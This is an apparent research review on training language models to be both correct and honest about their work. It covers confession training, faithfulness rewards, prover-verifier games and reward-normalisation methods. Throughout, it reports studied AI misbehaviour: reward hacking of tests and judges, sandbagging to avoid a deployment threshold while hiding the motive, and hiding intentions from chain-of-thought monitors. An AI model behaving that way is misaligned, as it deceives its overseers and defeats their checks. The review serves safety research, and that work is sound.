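The main objection to ranking transparency first is that a model can be very transparent by doing nothing. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes few false claims, much as the safest agent in GridNav earned no reward. How serious this is depends on the kind of transparency. A model can do its best work and then report truthfully on it, so many policies could be close to perfectly honest, and the choice among them would depend on task reward. But almost any text could be a little easier to follow, so strictly ranking legibility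 first would keep sacrificing correct answers for small improvements. Putting honest reporting first therefore seems much more reasonable than putting legibility first.

No published experiment appears to use reinforcement learning to train a language model with honesty ranked above correctness. The closest is probably *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2025), which ranks honesty above helpfulness and trains on pairs of responses instead of rewards. The model writes several responses to a question, scores them itself and writes an improved one. In each training pair, the preferred response is the more honest one or, if they tie on honesty, the more helpful one. On questions that test honesty, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average honesty score, as scored by GPT-4o, rose from 6.30 to 7.75, and its helpfulness score from 7.75 to 7.83.

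The ranking may have contributed little. Huang and colleagues kept a question only if the improved response beat all the others on both honesty and helpfulness, so the order of the two objectives makes no difference to any pair that includes the improved response. They also weighted each pair based on the difference between the two responses' total scores. If one response is two points more honest and two points less helpful than the other, the totals are equal and the pair has a weight of zero. The pairs in which honesty and helpfulness conflict most evenly therefore have the least effect on training, even though a ranking is meant to settle those conflicts.

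## Keeping the two rewards apart

A ranking settles conflicts between correctness and transparency in advance. Developers can also try to prevent these conflicts by using a separate text, training method or model for each reward. If one score covers both an answer and the model's account of it, the model can lose its task reward by admitting that it cheated. If the account is a separate text with its own reward, the model can admit to cheating without losing any reward.

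### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking trained to report on its own answers. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty.

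The answer has its own reward, which covers correctness, style, safety and other qualities, and the honesty score never changes it. To see what this separation does, let $o$ be the answer together with its reasoning, $c$ the confession and $h$ the honesty score. If a developer simply maximised the average honesty score, the gradient would have two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[h] = \mathbb{E}\big[h\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[h\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid o)\big]$$

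The first part makes an answer more likely if honest confessions tend to follow it, and the second makes the honest confession more likely. Training the confession separately keeps only the second part, so training doesn't reward the model for choosing answers that are easy to confess to.

Among the four hypothetical policies, the answer's reward selects A, the most accurate. Only 30% of A's responses are transparent, and confession training is not meant to change that. It adds a report to each response, and the rewards give the model no reason to make any report dishonest.

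### Why admitting a cheat costs nothing

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the confession to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, collect a reward and still keep what it earned by misbehaving. In the paper's example, a model faces a hard programming problem. A genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance, so training favours the hack.

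Nothing the model writes in its confession can change the reward for its answer. Denying the hack might also fool the confession judge half of the time. But a model that knowingly cheated can point to the evidence, and a judge can check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half of the time, admitting the hack earns more than denying it.

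Suppose the judge accepts 90% of admissions and 50% of denials. If the model had to admit the hack in the answer itself, and lost the task reward for it, then under a weighted sum the expected reward would be $0.5 + 0.5\lambda$ for a denial and $0.9\lambda$ for an admission. Admitting the hack would give the higher reward only if $\lambda$ were above 1.25. With a separate confession, admitting it gives the higher reward at any positive $\lambda$.

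This works only if developers never use confessions to find cheated answers and take away their reward. Otherwise, the model would again lose reward by admitting a cheat. The argument also assumes that an honest account is easier to support than a lie, which may not hold for a model very good at lying. And confessions don't discourage the cheating itself, since the hack still earns an average of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the genuine attempt.

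### The tests on GPT-5 Thinking

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as hallucinating, breaking instructions and hacking a grader. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. A model that misbehaved in 10% of cases and did not confess in 44% of those cases would get the same figure.

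How often the model confesses when it misbehaves is more informative. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations the model confessed to misbehaviour at least half of the time. Particle.news' *OpenAI Tests 'Confession' Channel to Get AI Models to Admit Misbehavior* gives an average confession rate of 74.3%. If that average covers only cases of misbehaviour, the model did not confess in about a quarter of them.

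*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* also gives a breakdown for five hallucination tests. The shares add up to 95.3%, and the summary does not account for the remaining 4.7%.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed to a hallucination in about 21% of the responses that had none, so a developer who relied on the confessions would have to check many false alarms.

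It is hard to tell how much of this honesty came from the training, because GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it and OpenAI had chosen tests to provoke bad answers rather than dishonest confessions. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report that it had failed to follow an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

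One test gave the opposite result. It measured sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, and the prompt gave the model a reason to do so by saying that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues describe these as borderline cases. But a developer would most want to know the motive, and could read a confession that omits it as an admission of ordinary mistakes.

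### Training against a weak judge

The most direct evidence for the idea comes from an experiment that deliberately used a judge the model could fool. The tasks set word limits for each sentence. One asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length.

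The same weak model judged the confessions. As training went on, this judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the limits, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the trained model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures. Its confessions were also highly accurate when it had followed the instructions, so it wasn't simply confessing every time.

In this task, admitting the failure was clearly easier than defending the answer. A judge that can't reliably count every sentence may still be able to check one sentence that the confession identifies as too short. Many other failures, such as a subtly biased analysis or a search that missed something, are harder to demonstrate, so honesty may have less of an advantage there.

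A small replication used a similar task with Qwen3-8B, an open model. After 100 training steps, the model still fully followed the word limits in only about 10% of its answers, but its confessions had become more honest. They stayed honest when a system prompt pressured the model to appear compliant. When the prompt included an explicit order to claim full compliance, the model confessed to only about 3% of its failures.

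The replication supports the idea of separate rewards, but it doesn't test whether honest confessions are the easiest way to satisfy a fallible judge, because a program counted the words and rewarded confessions that matched the true counts. The prompt also told the model to write a word count after each sentence, so the model didn't discover the bracket trick itself.

Both experiments suggest that many false confessions come from confusion. OpenAI found that when GPT-5 Thinking failed to confess, it had usually misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or hadn't noticed its mistake. In the replication, making untrained models number every word before confessing removed most of their false claims. A reward for honesty can't make a model report a mistake it can't detect, though it may encourage the model to check.

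### Two rewards in one network

The obvious objection is that the answer and the confession come from the same network, so each reward changes the parameters that produce both. If $g_r$ is the gradient for the answer's reward and $g_h$ the gradient for the confession's reward, a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_h$ changes the average answer reward by about

$$\eta\, g_r \cdot g_h$$

Separate rewards remove the model's incentive to trade honesty for a better answer score, but they don't guarantee that training on one won't affect the other. When the two gradients conflict, a small training step that raises one reward lowers the other. A model that learns to present hacked answers confidently might also start to write confident confessions.

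This didn't happen in the experiment with the weak judge. The model learned to deceive the judge in its answers while its confessions became more honest, so one network can develop both habits at the same time. But OpenAI used relatively little computation and data, and a much longer training run could produce more interference.

Using the same network for the answer and the confession may also help. Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession can draw on its internal activations from when it wrote the answer, including information that never appeared in its reasoning text. A separate monitor can't do this. They have not yet measured how much this helps, but they suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's.

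A confession also lets developers reward honesty without scoring the reasoning that led to the answer. Scoring that reasoning can backfire. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that strong training against a chain-of-thought monitor can teach a model to hide its intentions while it keeps cheating.

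Developers have found this policy hard to follow in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, at least the second such incident at the company. Even when a developer follows the policy perfectly, rewards for a model's outputs can spill over into its reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes this spillover and calls it very plausible that it matters more than a small amount of accidental training.

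Confessions can't fully replace the chain of thought as something to monitor. In tests by Barak and colleagues, a monitor often did worse when given only the confession than when given only the chain of thought. Many of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a confession about broken instructions may not mention. But confessions still worked when the model answered without any chain of thought, so they could remain useful if future models stop reasoning in readable text.

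### Separate training methods

In the method that Sivakumaran and colleagues propose, the transparency reward does train the chain of thought, but correctness has to come from a different kind of training. They call it REMUL, for Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners. One model, the speaker, solves a problem. The training code cuts off its reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and three listener models each continue every fragment to an answer. The speaker's reward counts how many of these answers match its own, whether or not they are correct:

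$$r_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}(a_{ij} = a)$$

Here $a$ is the speaker's answer and $a_{ij}$ is the answer of listener $i$ after reading fragment $j$.

A second stage then uses supervised training to recover accuracy. It trains a LoRA add-on to raise the probability of the correct final answer, with no training loss on the reasoning tokens. Sivakumaran and colleagues compared the resulting model with models trained on either reward alone and on the sum of both. The table shows their results averaged over four reasoning benchmarks.

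| Training | Qwen3-14B accuracy (%) | Qwen3-14B hints acknowledged (%) | Phi-4 accuracy (%) | Phi-4 hints acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 51.5 | 56.7 |
| Faithfulness only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 49.3 | 60.4 |
| Correctness only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 54.6 | 55.3 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8 | 63.7 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 53.0 | 59.2 |

REMUL improved accuracy and hint acknowledgment for both models. The resulting models were less accurate than those trained for correctness alone and acknowledged fewer hints than those trained for faithfulness alone, but they did better than a mixture of the two would. For Qwen, a mixture that acknowledged 68.4% of hints would be only about 49.5% accurate.

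The joint reward made both models worse on both measures than they had been before training. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two rewards conflict. During training, the faithfulness score rose more slowly than it did when only faithfulness was rewarded, and the correctness score hardly improved.

They call this joint reward "balanced", but the formula in the paper is

$$r_{\text{bal}} = r_{\text{match}} + 3 \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{correct})$$

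Faithfulness can earn up to nine points and correctness only three. A wrong answer that all nine continuations match earns 9, while a correct answer that five of them match earns 8. The two parts would have equal maximums if the code averaged over the three fragments instead of adding them up, but the paper describes a sum. (With GRPO, the effective weights also depend on how much each reward varies within a group.)

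The imbalance could explain why accuracy stagnated, but not why the models acknowledged fewer hints, since a reward that favours faithfulness should have helped with that. The two rewards may well conflict, but the experiment compares REMUL with only one sum, at one weight. Sivakumaran and colleagues did not test a success gate, and they did not normalise the two rewards separately, as *Faithful GRPO* did. REMUL also had one more stage of training than the joint reward. The results show that the two-stage method can work, but not that it is better than a well-designed combined reward.

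The gains in acknowledgement are also less certain than they appear from the averages. The test covers only questions on which the hint changed the answer, and for Qwen3-14B two of the four benchmarks had 100 such questions or fewer. On each of those two, the model acknowledged just one more hint with REMUL. Most of the evidence comes from the largest benchmark, a set of logic puzzles, where the acknowledgement rate rose from 67.3% to 70.1% over roughly 1,250 cases. REMUL also made the model adopt hinted answers slightly more often, up from 38.6% to 41.8% of the time.

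Other measures did improve. On average, the area over the curve for early answering rose by 0.033 for Qwen3-14B, which suggests that its answers depended more on the full reasoning. Training for faithfulness alone had raised it by 0.054, so the supervised second stage seems to have undone some of the gain. This is a plausible side effect of training only the answer tokens. When the reasoning in an example points to the wrong answer, the second stage still teaches the model to give the right one, and so to rely less on its reasoning.

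Sivakumaran and colleagues also tried rewarding models directly for acknowledging hints. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the acknowledgement rate to about 78%, but accuracy fell by almost 5 points and the area over the curve for early answering fell on every benchmark. The listeners' reward appears to have changed more than how often the model mentions hints.

### Provers and verifiers

Earlier work tried to make a single model both correct and easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge the solutions. The prover tried to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the verifier learned from the new solutions, and the prover started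 again against the improved verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes. Solutions from the helpful prover in the game were as easy to judge as the starting model's and considerably more accurate, but less accurate than those from the prover trained only for correctness. The researchers call this lost accuracy a legibility tax. A later paper puts it at 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone.

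The reward that worked best in the game resembled the reversed gate. A helpful solution that convinced the verifier less than average received −1 whether or not it was correct. A more convincing one gained points if it was correct and lost them if it was wrong. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a success gate, which paid a correct solution according to the verifier's score and gave a wrong one a fixed −2. With the gate, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. (They also note that they may not have tuned this version well.)

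The game also provides some evidence that training one network in two roles can make it worse at one of them. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues think this may be because it shared its parameters with the sneaky prover. They suggested training one model to find the answer and a second to turn its working into a solution that people can check.

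### A separate translator

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put this suggestion into practice. They first train a solver for correct answers and then stop training it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working and earns a reward for convincing a small verifier, but only if it keeps the solver's answer. A sneaky translator tries to convince the same verifier of wrong answers. Since the transparency reward never reaches the solver, it can't make the solver less accurate.

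Kim and Lee prove a theorem about this game under the assumption that the verifier chooses its strategy first and the translators then respond as well as they can. At any equilibrium, three properties hold:

- the translator always keeps the solver's answer
- the verifier fully accepts the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct
- the verifier fully rejects every possible solution with a wrong answer

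Conversely, any translator and verifier with these properties form part of an equilibrium. In the proof, the verifier's loss must be zero at equilibrium because a verifier that classifies every solution correctly has zero loss. If a wrong solution could still convince the verifier, the sneaky translator would switch to it, and the loss would no longer be zero. The helpful translator keeps the solver's answer because the reward lost by changing it always exceeds any gain from being more persuasive.

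This guarantee is weaker than it may appear because it assumes a perfect verifier, whereas the method is meant to help a verifier that can't solve the problems itself. A perfect verifier could ignore the explanation and look only at the final answer. A translator that wrote down the solver's answer with no explanation would then satisfy all three conditions. In practice, the limits of a small verifier may lead the translator to include an explanation, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

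Kim and Lee used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters as solver and translator, and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. They tested accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The gap between the last two rows probably exaggerates the benefit of separation. In the ordinary game, the prover had to write its checkable solution straight away, while the translator could read the solver's working first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference may be another main cause of the ordinary game's low accuracy. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover reason privately before writing its solution.

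They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. The translations became shorter and more structured over eight rounds of training, but one example shows that this doesn't necessarily make them easier to check. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the translator wrote out the final step, $42 + 126 = 168$. After training, it calculated 126 and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

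The reward also encourages the translator to make a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average. A translation that convinces the verifier less than the group's average receives −2, even if the solver's answer is wrong. A more convincing translation of a wrong answer loses points in proportion to how convincing it is, but with groups of four it always loses fewer than 2. The translator can't report that the solver's working looks mistaken, because it must keep the answer.

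Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, whether or not the translation reflects how the solver found it. The distinction matters little for a mathematical proof, which a reader can check regardless of where it came from, but much more for an agent like the program-repair model that hardcoded the expected outputs. A translator could turn that model's work into a clear explanation of a repair that never happened.

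## Do better weights solve the problem?

A combined reward can leave a model less accurate or less transparent for several reasons. The developer may have chosen bad weights. The form of the combination may be wrong, as Verma concluded before putting the search agent's extra rewards behind a gate. Or the optimiser, the procedure that turns rewards into training updates, may have distorted a sensible reward. Any of these could explain why the joint reward in the REMUL experiment did so badly.

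Weights are the easiest of these to change. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses a relatively high weight to prioritize honestly stated confidence. How much a developer can achieve this way is disputed.

### How GRPO merges different responses

Liu and colleagues think more of the problem comes from the optimiser. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total. They show what this loses using a small example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards.

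Suppose the first response earns neither reward. If the second is correct but opaque, the totals are 0 and 1. If it is correct and transparent, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. The second response therefore gets no more reinforcement for earning both rewards than for earning one. Liu and colleagues call this reward collapse.

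Their alternative, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_i = w_r\,\frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + w_h\,\frac{h_i - \mathrm{mean}(h)}{\mathrm{std}(h)}$$

If every response in the group gets the same score on one reward, that reward's term is zero. A second normalisation, across the whole batch of prompts, keeps the overall scale steady. Before that second step, the response that earns both rewards has an advantage of 1.41, and the one that earns only the task reward has 0.71.

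In larger groups, GRPO distinguishes a total of 1 from a total of 2, but it still gives two responses with the same total the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that this also holds for continuous scores. For example, a response that scores 0.9 and 0.2 on two equally weighted rewards gets the same advantage as one that scores 0.2 and 0.9.

A developer who adds two rewards with equal weights treats them as interchangeable, and should expect equal totals to count equally. GDPO's clearer benefit is that the weights keep their effect. When every response to a prompt fails the task, GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight on transparency. GDPO applies the weight after normalising, so a small weight still produces a small update.

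### What normalisation can't decide

Now suppose one response is correct but opaque and the other is wrong but transparent. With equal weights, both totals are 1 and GRPO gives both responses an advantage of zero. Under GDPO, the correct response gains 0.71 for correctness and loses 0.71 for opacity, and the reverse holds for the wrong response, so both advantages are again zero. A success gate withholds the transparency reward from the wrong response, so the totals become 1 and 0 and training favours the correct one.

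Unequal weights would also break the tie. With a transparency weight of 0.9, GRPO gives the correct response the full +0.71, and with a weight of 1.1 it gives −0.71. GDPO gives about +0.07 and −0.07, which is much more sensible for such a small change in weight. With either method, the developer still has to decide how much correctness an explanation is worth.

Normalisation also cannot turn a reward into a requirement. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, criticises GDPO for treating safety as just one of five normalised rewards. The same objection applies to transparency when its purpose is to catch dangerous mistakes.

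Separate normalisation also changes the exchange rate between the rewards. Suppose that one of eight responses is correct and four are transparent. The correct response gets 2.47 for its correctness, while each transparent response gets only 0.94 for its transparency. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues do. The population version used in earlier sections gives 2.65 and 1, which match the formula $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ that *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives for a reward earned by a share $p$ of the group.)

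Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that, for each prompt, GDPO in effect divides the weight on a reward by that reward's standard deviation within the group. In the example the standard deviations are 0.35 for correctness and 0.53 for transparency, so equal weights make correctness count about 1.5 times as much as transparency.

That may suit a developer when correct answers are rare. However, the standard deviation is just as small when seven of the eight responses earn a reward as when only one does. Suppose four responses are correct and only one, a correct one, is opaque. Its advantage is $0.94 - 2.47 = -1.54$ (computed before rounding), while a wrong but transparent response gets $-0.94 + 0.35 = -0.58$. GRPO would have given these two responses the same advantage. Here, training pushes hardest against a correct answer, even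 though the developer set equal weights.

A developer who badly wants to eliminate the last opaque responses might welcome this, but the rate depends on how the other responses to the same prompt turned out. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) avoids the problem by rescaling all the rewards' advantages by the same factor, which preserves their ratios.

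### Weights against gates

Liu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether weights can replace a gate. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. The experiment didn't measure transparency.

Keeping to the length limit was much easier than solving the problems. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, the length reward was close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. They argue that when two rewards differ this much in difficulty, a model will optimize the easier one almost regardless of the weights.

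For the 7-billion-parameter model, they fixed the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length, then repeated the runs with the length reward gated on success. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% and went over the limit in 85.6% of responses.

| Length weight | GRPO, sum | GRPO, gate | GDPO, sum | GDPO, gate |
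|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little, and violations stayed at 2.5% or below. The gate had a much larger effect. At equal weights, it raised accuracy with GRPO from 50.2% to 53.3%, but violations rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. With GDPO, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% and violations from 0.2% to 12.3%.

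Liu and colleagues conclude that a gate enforces priorities better than weights do, but the full set of runs is less favourable to the gate than the comparison at equal weights. With GRPO, a plain sum at a length weight of 0.25 reached the same 53.3% accuracy as the gate at equal weights, with violations of 4.9% compared with the gate's 29.2%. Across all five mathematics benchmarks, the gate at equal weights left GRPO's average accuracy unchanged at 68.3% and raised violations from 0.9% to 10.7%. With GDPO, the gate raised average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4%.

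The gated runs reached accuracies that no sum reached, but they broke the length limit far more often. A sum with a length weight of 0.1 or 0.05 might have done the same, but Liu and colleagues didn't test weights below 0.25. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and several of the gaps in the table are about that size.

Moderate changes in weight did little, as the four hypothetical policies would lead us to expect. Any weight between 1/6 and 4 selects B among those policies. If a model can meet the length limit with only a small loss of accuracy, a summed reward should favor doing so over a wide range of weights, and the developer has to choose a weight outside that range to see a change.

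### What carries over to transparency

The arithmetic of ties and exchange rates applies to any two rewards. The difficulty gap probably also appears when the transparency reward is easy to earn, as with tidy formatting, quoting a retrieved passage or scoring well with the weak judge of reasoning that Fan and colleagues used.

Some kinds of transparency could be harder to learn than the task itself. For example, an accurate account of a failed repair may be harder to produce than a program that passes the tests. Even format isn't always the easier reward to earn. In tool-calling runs reported in *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), correctness levelled off by about step 30, and most of the rise in the format reward came after that.

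The harm from a violation differs too. An overlong answer wastes computation, but if a gate made 29% of responses opaque instead of 2%, readers could be unable to check many of the model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues report only the overall rate of violations, so we can't tell how many were on wrong answers.

Kancheti and colleagues ran the closest test with a transparency reward. They credited separate normalisation with most of their improvement, although the comparison wasn't quite fair. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) applies separate normalisation to stated confidence. It rewards the model for stating a confidence close to a target that combines whether the answer was correct with the share of correct answers in its group.

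### Results from other researchers

GDPO did better than GRPO in most of Liu and colleagues' own comparisons. Ye and colleagues also found that separate normalisation improved image captions, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2% higher average accuracy with it on questions about images.

Other comparisons are less encouraging. He and colleagues repeated the tool-calling experiment on a newer version of the benchmark. Olaleye and colleagues also tested tool calling, with two to four rewards. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models on seven rewards. The table gives each study's own main measure of task performance, so scores are comparable only within a row.

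| Study | Task and model size | Rewards | GRPO (%) | GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5B | 2 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling, 3B | 2 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| He and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5B | 2 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| He and colleagues | Tool calling, 3B | 2 | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5B | 2 | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5B | 3 | 39.7 | 44.6 |
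| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5B | 4 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 0.5B | 7 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 1.5B | 7 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 3B | 7 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 7B | 7 | 47.3 | 48.9 |

GDPO is clearly ahead in a few rows and about level in most of the others. In the row with the largest gap, the standard deviation of scores across seven random seeds was 7.6 points for GRPO and 1.2 points for GDPO. So separate normalisation may sometimes help by preventing bad runs.

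Hu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that reward collapse is the main problem. Their own method keeps GRPO's summed reward and changes only the number it divides by, which is the same for every response in a group, so responses with equal totals still get equal advantages. Yet this method averaged 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than GDPO across all four model sizes. The gains must come from how strongly each prompt counts in training, since the order of the responses within a group doesn't change.

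### Verma's four failed runs

Verma tried separate normalisation on the search agent, but it didn't help. His method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, normalises five rewards (F1, grounding, cost, redundancy and invalid actions) separately within each group and then combines them. He also abbreviates it to GDPO, and warns readers not to confuse it with NVIDIA's GDPO.

| Run | Design | Outcome |
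|---|---|---|
| G1 | The five rewards, normalised separately | Failed; no best score measured |
| G2 | Rewards for search strategy | Unstable or crashed; no best score measured |
| G3 | Strategy rewards behind a gate | Ran out of memory at about step 213, with no learning |
| G4 | A budget based on marginal utility | No learning by about step 250 |

None of them beat the earlier agent, which used a single gated reward. Verma argues that this is because the method needs independent rewards, while the rewards in search are correlated. An agent that searches well tends to answer correctly, ground its answer and spend more. He argues that normalising correlated rewards separately produces updates that partly cancel one another.

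That can't be quite right as stated, because positively correlated rewards reinforce each other when added. The cancellation must come from the penalties. A search that improves F1 and grounding also raises the cost penalty, which offsets some of the gain. This penalty could be small in the original reward, but separate normalisation puts it on the same scale as F1 unless the weights compensate. Verma's other diagnosis, that the extra rewards diluted the F1 signal, fits this account better, since F1 would be only one of five equally weighted terms if the weights were equal.

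Verma calls the outcome "a clean negative", which seems too strong because one of the four runs ran out of memory and two have no measured best score. The runs also differed from the successful agent in ways other than normalisation. Verma's chapter on them doesn't mention normalising across the batch, and Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without that step. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses NVIDIA's version to train a search agent, so the method can probably work on at least some search tasks.

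In the failed runs, the number of search turns per question spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma now treats a rise to 1.5 times the usual number as a warning, and this signal may be useful elsewhere.

### Weights that follow progress

He et al. see a different flaw in GDPO. When a model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences between responses may be mostly noise, and normalising each reward separately enlarges them. In their four-response example, differences of 0.05 on a nearly perfect reward become normalised scores of ±1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 for a real difference on the other reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small reward spread similarly makes GRPO's updates noisier.

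This matters more for continuous scores than for pass-or-fail ones, especially when a judge model rates transparency on a fine scale. To address this, He and colleagues weight each reward by its current standard deviation divided by its mean. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this weighting raised GDPO's score from 35.6% to 36.6%, slightly above GRPO's.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead reduce the weight on a reward as its average approaches the maximum. If $s_k$ is how far the average has risen from the lowest possible score to the highest, on a scale from 0 to 1, the weight becomes

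$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^\gamma$$

With $\gamma = 1$, if transparency averages 95% and correctness averages 40%, equal weights become 0.05 for transparency and 0.6 for correctness. In mathematics experiments with rewards for correctness, length and sometimes format, this reweighting improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each setting had only one training run.

The method gives the transparency reward the least weight when only a few opaque responses are left, and those may be the ones a developer most needs to eliminate. A constraint also lowers the weight once the model is doing well, but the developer chooses the threshold.

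Another group of methods tries to remove the correlation between rewards. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, argue that adding correlated rewards counts the same information twice. Olaleye and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found a trap. With two rewards weighted $a$ and $b$, removing the correlation gives the lighter one a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds

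$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with these weights, a format reward paid only for correct answers had a correlation of about 0.98 with correctness early in training. The average format reward then fell from 0.67 to 0.13 as accuracy rose, because the method had made correct but unformatted answers the most rewarding kind. A transparency reward behind a success gate is also correlated with correctness by design, so the same correction could train a model to give opaque correct answers. (With two equal weights, the reversal doesn't occur.)

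### An experiment that could settle it

A developer can combine a gate with separate normalisation. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which trains a model to diagnose unsafe agent behaviour, gives no reward if the response omits its analysis, and otherwise normalises three correctness rewards separately with GDPO. Researchers would have to vary the gate and the normalisation independently, with a real transparency reward, to find out how much each contributes. A natural starting point would be *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), which trains a model with GRPO on a sum that includes correctness and faithfulness.

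The experiment would train the same model on the same data with a sum and with a success gate, each under both GRPO and GDPO. Testing these four combinations at eight weights from 0.01 to 4, with three random seeds, would take 96 runs, which is feasible for a small model. Further runs could replace the weight with a minimum level of transparency. A judge not used in training would score transparency separately for correct and failed responses.

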